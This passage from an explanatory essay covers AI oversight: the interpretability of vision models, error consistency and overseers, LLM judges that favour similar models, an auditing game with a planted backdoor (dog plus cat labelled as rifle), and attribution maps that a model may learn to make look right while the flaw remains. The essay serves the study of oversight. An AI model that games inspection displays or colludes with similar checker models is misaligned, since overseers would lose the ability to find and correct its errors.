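| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on the first three measures. Small gaps between plausibility scores can matter, because the scores ranged only from 0.13 to 0.35 and mismatched descriptions and images averaged 0.19. Other scoring models gave similar results, so the order is less likely to be a result of using CLIP for scoring.

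The only direct comparison of size is between ViT-S and ViT-B. The larger model's features were easier to locate and about as easy to describe. One pair is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that larger size makes features harder to interpret.

#### Human alignment and readable features

Colin and colleagues also tested whether models that match people have features that people can interpret, and found that this depended on the kind of match. Across the six models, coarse alignment on THINGS, which compares broadly different objects, had rank correlations of 0.84 with localizability and 0.85 with both semanticity measures. For the coarse judgements from Levels, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not statistically significant.

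Fine alignment, such as agreement about which of two butterflies looks more like a third, had no reliable relationship with either task, and neither did overlap with the image regions that people use. A model can use the same image regions as a person and match that person's judgments about small differences, yet still have features that people find hard to interpret.

The best predictor was whether a feature responded in a small, well-defined part of the image, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. People can locate a feature that responds to a wheel more easily than one that responds faintly across a whole street. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and people located its features much more accurately than DINOv2's.

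#### What six models can establish

Six models are too few to support the study's conclusion that interpretability and capability are unrelated. Interpretability had correlations of −0.48 to −0.60 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.54 to −0.77 with the ability to outline objects, none of them significant. With six models and no ties, an exact test requires a rank correlation of about 0.89 to reach the usual 5% level, so it could miss a substantial decline in interpretability as capability rises. The link between interpretability and coarse alignment is only borderline by the same standard.

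The test may favour the two models trained on labels. The researchers chose features for their importance in naming ImageNet categories, which is close to what label training teaches. Foundation models might have many readable features that matter for other tasks. Almost all the models were also the same size, and the researchers examined only the final representation of each.

Even so, the result fits poorly with Shah's argument. Foundation models learn from broader data than ordinary classifiers do, which should have pushed them towards the features people use, but these four moved away from those features. They are still far from the general systems Shah had in mind, so his prediction could hold later.

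### Foreseeing errors and catching them

An overseer often has to decide which of a model's answers to check. This is easier when the model fails on the images that people find hard, because the overseer can concentrate on those. If it fails on images that look easy, the overseer will have no warning of its errors.

Error consistency gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a person and a model each label 80% of images correctly. The table splits the model's errors by whether the person labels the same image correctly.

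| Error consistency (κ) | Model errors on images the person also gets wrong | Model errors on images the person gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

If a person misclassifies a fifth of the images and κ is 0, those images contain only a fifth of the model's errors, as a random fifth would. When κ is 0.5, close to the level a few frontier models reach on silhouettes, they contain three fifths, so human-like errors are easier to foresee.

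Mistakes that the model shares with people are also harder to correct. At κ = 0.5, a person labelling the images independently would spot only 40% of the model's errors, compared with 80% at κ = 0, so a second opinion is more useful when the model diverges from people. Convergence helps an overseer decide where to look. An overseer who knows in advance that an image is difficult can take more time, order another test or ask a specialist, but one who only glances at each answer will approve many of the shared mistakes.

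#### When the checker is another model

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) presents evidence that it is valuable for language models to make different mistakes. The paper measures similarity between models with a variant of error consistency that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

In the first experiment, nine models judged whether other models' written answers to difficult questions were correct, without seeing an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. This was partly justified, because the similar models were often more accurate. But after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, similarity and score still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. One large Qwen model, for example, judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the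 time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

The second experiment trained larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on labels produced by small models with 1 to 3 billion. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model's accuracy rose on average from 75.1% to 82.5%. The gain was greater when the two models' mistakes had been less similar before training (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in their accuracy). The larger models also learned to answer some questions that they got wrong when trained on the true answers, because the smaller models had learned something they had not.

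Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this continues, a second model will become a less independent check on the first at the same time as people come to depend more on such checks.

Hubinger hopes that an overseer with AI assistance could keep up with the model being overseen. The assistant might understand an alien concept that a person cannot, but it might also share the error that the person needs to find. Vision models pose some of the same risk, since the convolutional networks in *Beyond accuracy* tended to share mistakes with one another.

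The evidence is limited because Goel and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions and text, without images or human overseers, and did not vary a model's similarity to test the effect. A checker who makes different mistakes from the model is useful only if the checker is right often enough. A person who labels pictures at random makes very different mistakes from a good model but does not reliably catch the model's mistakes.

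### Reading features before deployment

Some failures are too rare to appear in ordinary testing, so an overseer may want to look for their causes inside the model. Hubinger describes an auditing game in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher has to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at examples of the network's errors.

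Human-like concepts make this search easier because the auditor has words for them and can judge whether they belong in the decision. Not every strange feature is a problem. Shah's example was a detector for "lemon tennis balls", an odd concept that a person can still name and test. A feature that responds reliably to something people have no word for is more troublesome.

Auditors may feel confident that they understand a model's features when they don't. In Colin and colleagues' study, participants reported the highest average confidence for DINOv2, yet it came last for both localizability and agreement between descriptions. People clicked in the wrong places and described the same feature in different ways. A safety review that only asked experts whether a model's features made sense could therefore pass the wrong model. Testing the experts' predictions on new images would be safer.

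Even when features are readable, checking them is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that applying their test to all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, the smallest network in their study, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Auditors of larger models will have to choose which features to examine or rely on software for much of the reading, and that software may share the model's blind spots.

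Training on human similarity judgements might help, since coarse alignment was associated with readable features. Colin and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. The AligNet models described earlier would be well suited to a test, because each can be compared with its original version.

### Checking the evidence behind a decision

An overseer can also use an attribution map to check which part of an image led to a particular answer. Suppose a model reports a tumour in a scan and the map highlights the edge of the picture. If the model normally uses the same evidence as a radiologist, this is a clear warning. If it has learned cues that radiologists do not use, the edge might contain a scanner label that happens to correlate with the diagnosis, or a real sign of disease that people overlook, and the overseer cannot tell which from the map alone.

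A map showing that a model relies on the same image regions as people is also weak evidence that it responds to the right features. In Colin and colleagues' comparison, overlap with human image regions correlated only weakly (0.14) with localizability, so knowing which region a model uses is little help in predicting whether people can tell what it has detected there. The map might highlight a tumour while the model responds to some irrelevant property of that region.

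Developers can use methods such as the neural harmonizer to train a model to produce more human-like maps. In an article that Hubinger quotes, Olah and his co-authors support giving models feedback on how they reach a decision, but warn that a model trained to look right in a particular display may learn to do so while the underlying problem remains. Overseers could then no longer use the map as an independent check and would need a different test, such as covering part of the image to see whether the answer changes.

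### Learning the machine's concepts

Divergence would be less of a problem for overseers if people could learn the new concepts. Researchers can test this in chess, because programs have been stronger than the best players for many years. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its network. This resembles the convergence phase, in which a system arrives at human concepts without copying people.

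Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts beyond the human ones. They represented a concept as a direction v in one layer of the network. To find it, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with an inferior sequence, and solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every step t

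Here z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the network's activations at step t in the preferred and inferior sequences. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strongly present in the preferred sequence. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, produces a direction that uses few activations. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Most of the directions were useless for teaching. The researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not learned it, and this step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because human games accounted for those concepts too well. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both steps.

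Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and declined on two.

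In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left a small weakness that made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but one grandmaster described a plan based on the same concept as "not natural".

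The experiment shows that a concept can be unfamiliar to the best human experts and still be learnable. It does not show how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts, because there was no comparison group and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this strength already look for such moves.

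The selection of concepts is a bigger obstacle to oversight. A teacher can discard every concept that is hard to pass on, but an overseer needs to understand the ones that affect important decisions, including any among the discarded 97.6%. The researchers also struggled to put the surviving concepts into words, so the grandmasters learned from examples, without a definition they could check.

Another advantage of chess over most visual tasks is that a strong program can calculate whether an unfamiliar move works. A radiologist who learned a new visual sign from a model would have to wait for biopsies or later scans to find out whether it indicated disease. Until then, the radiologist might be repeating the model's mistake and would be less likely to catch it.
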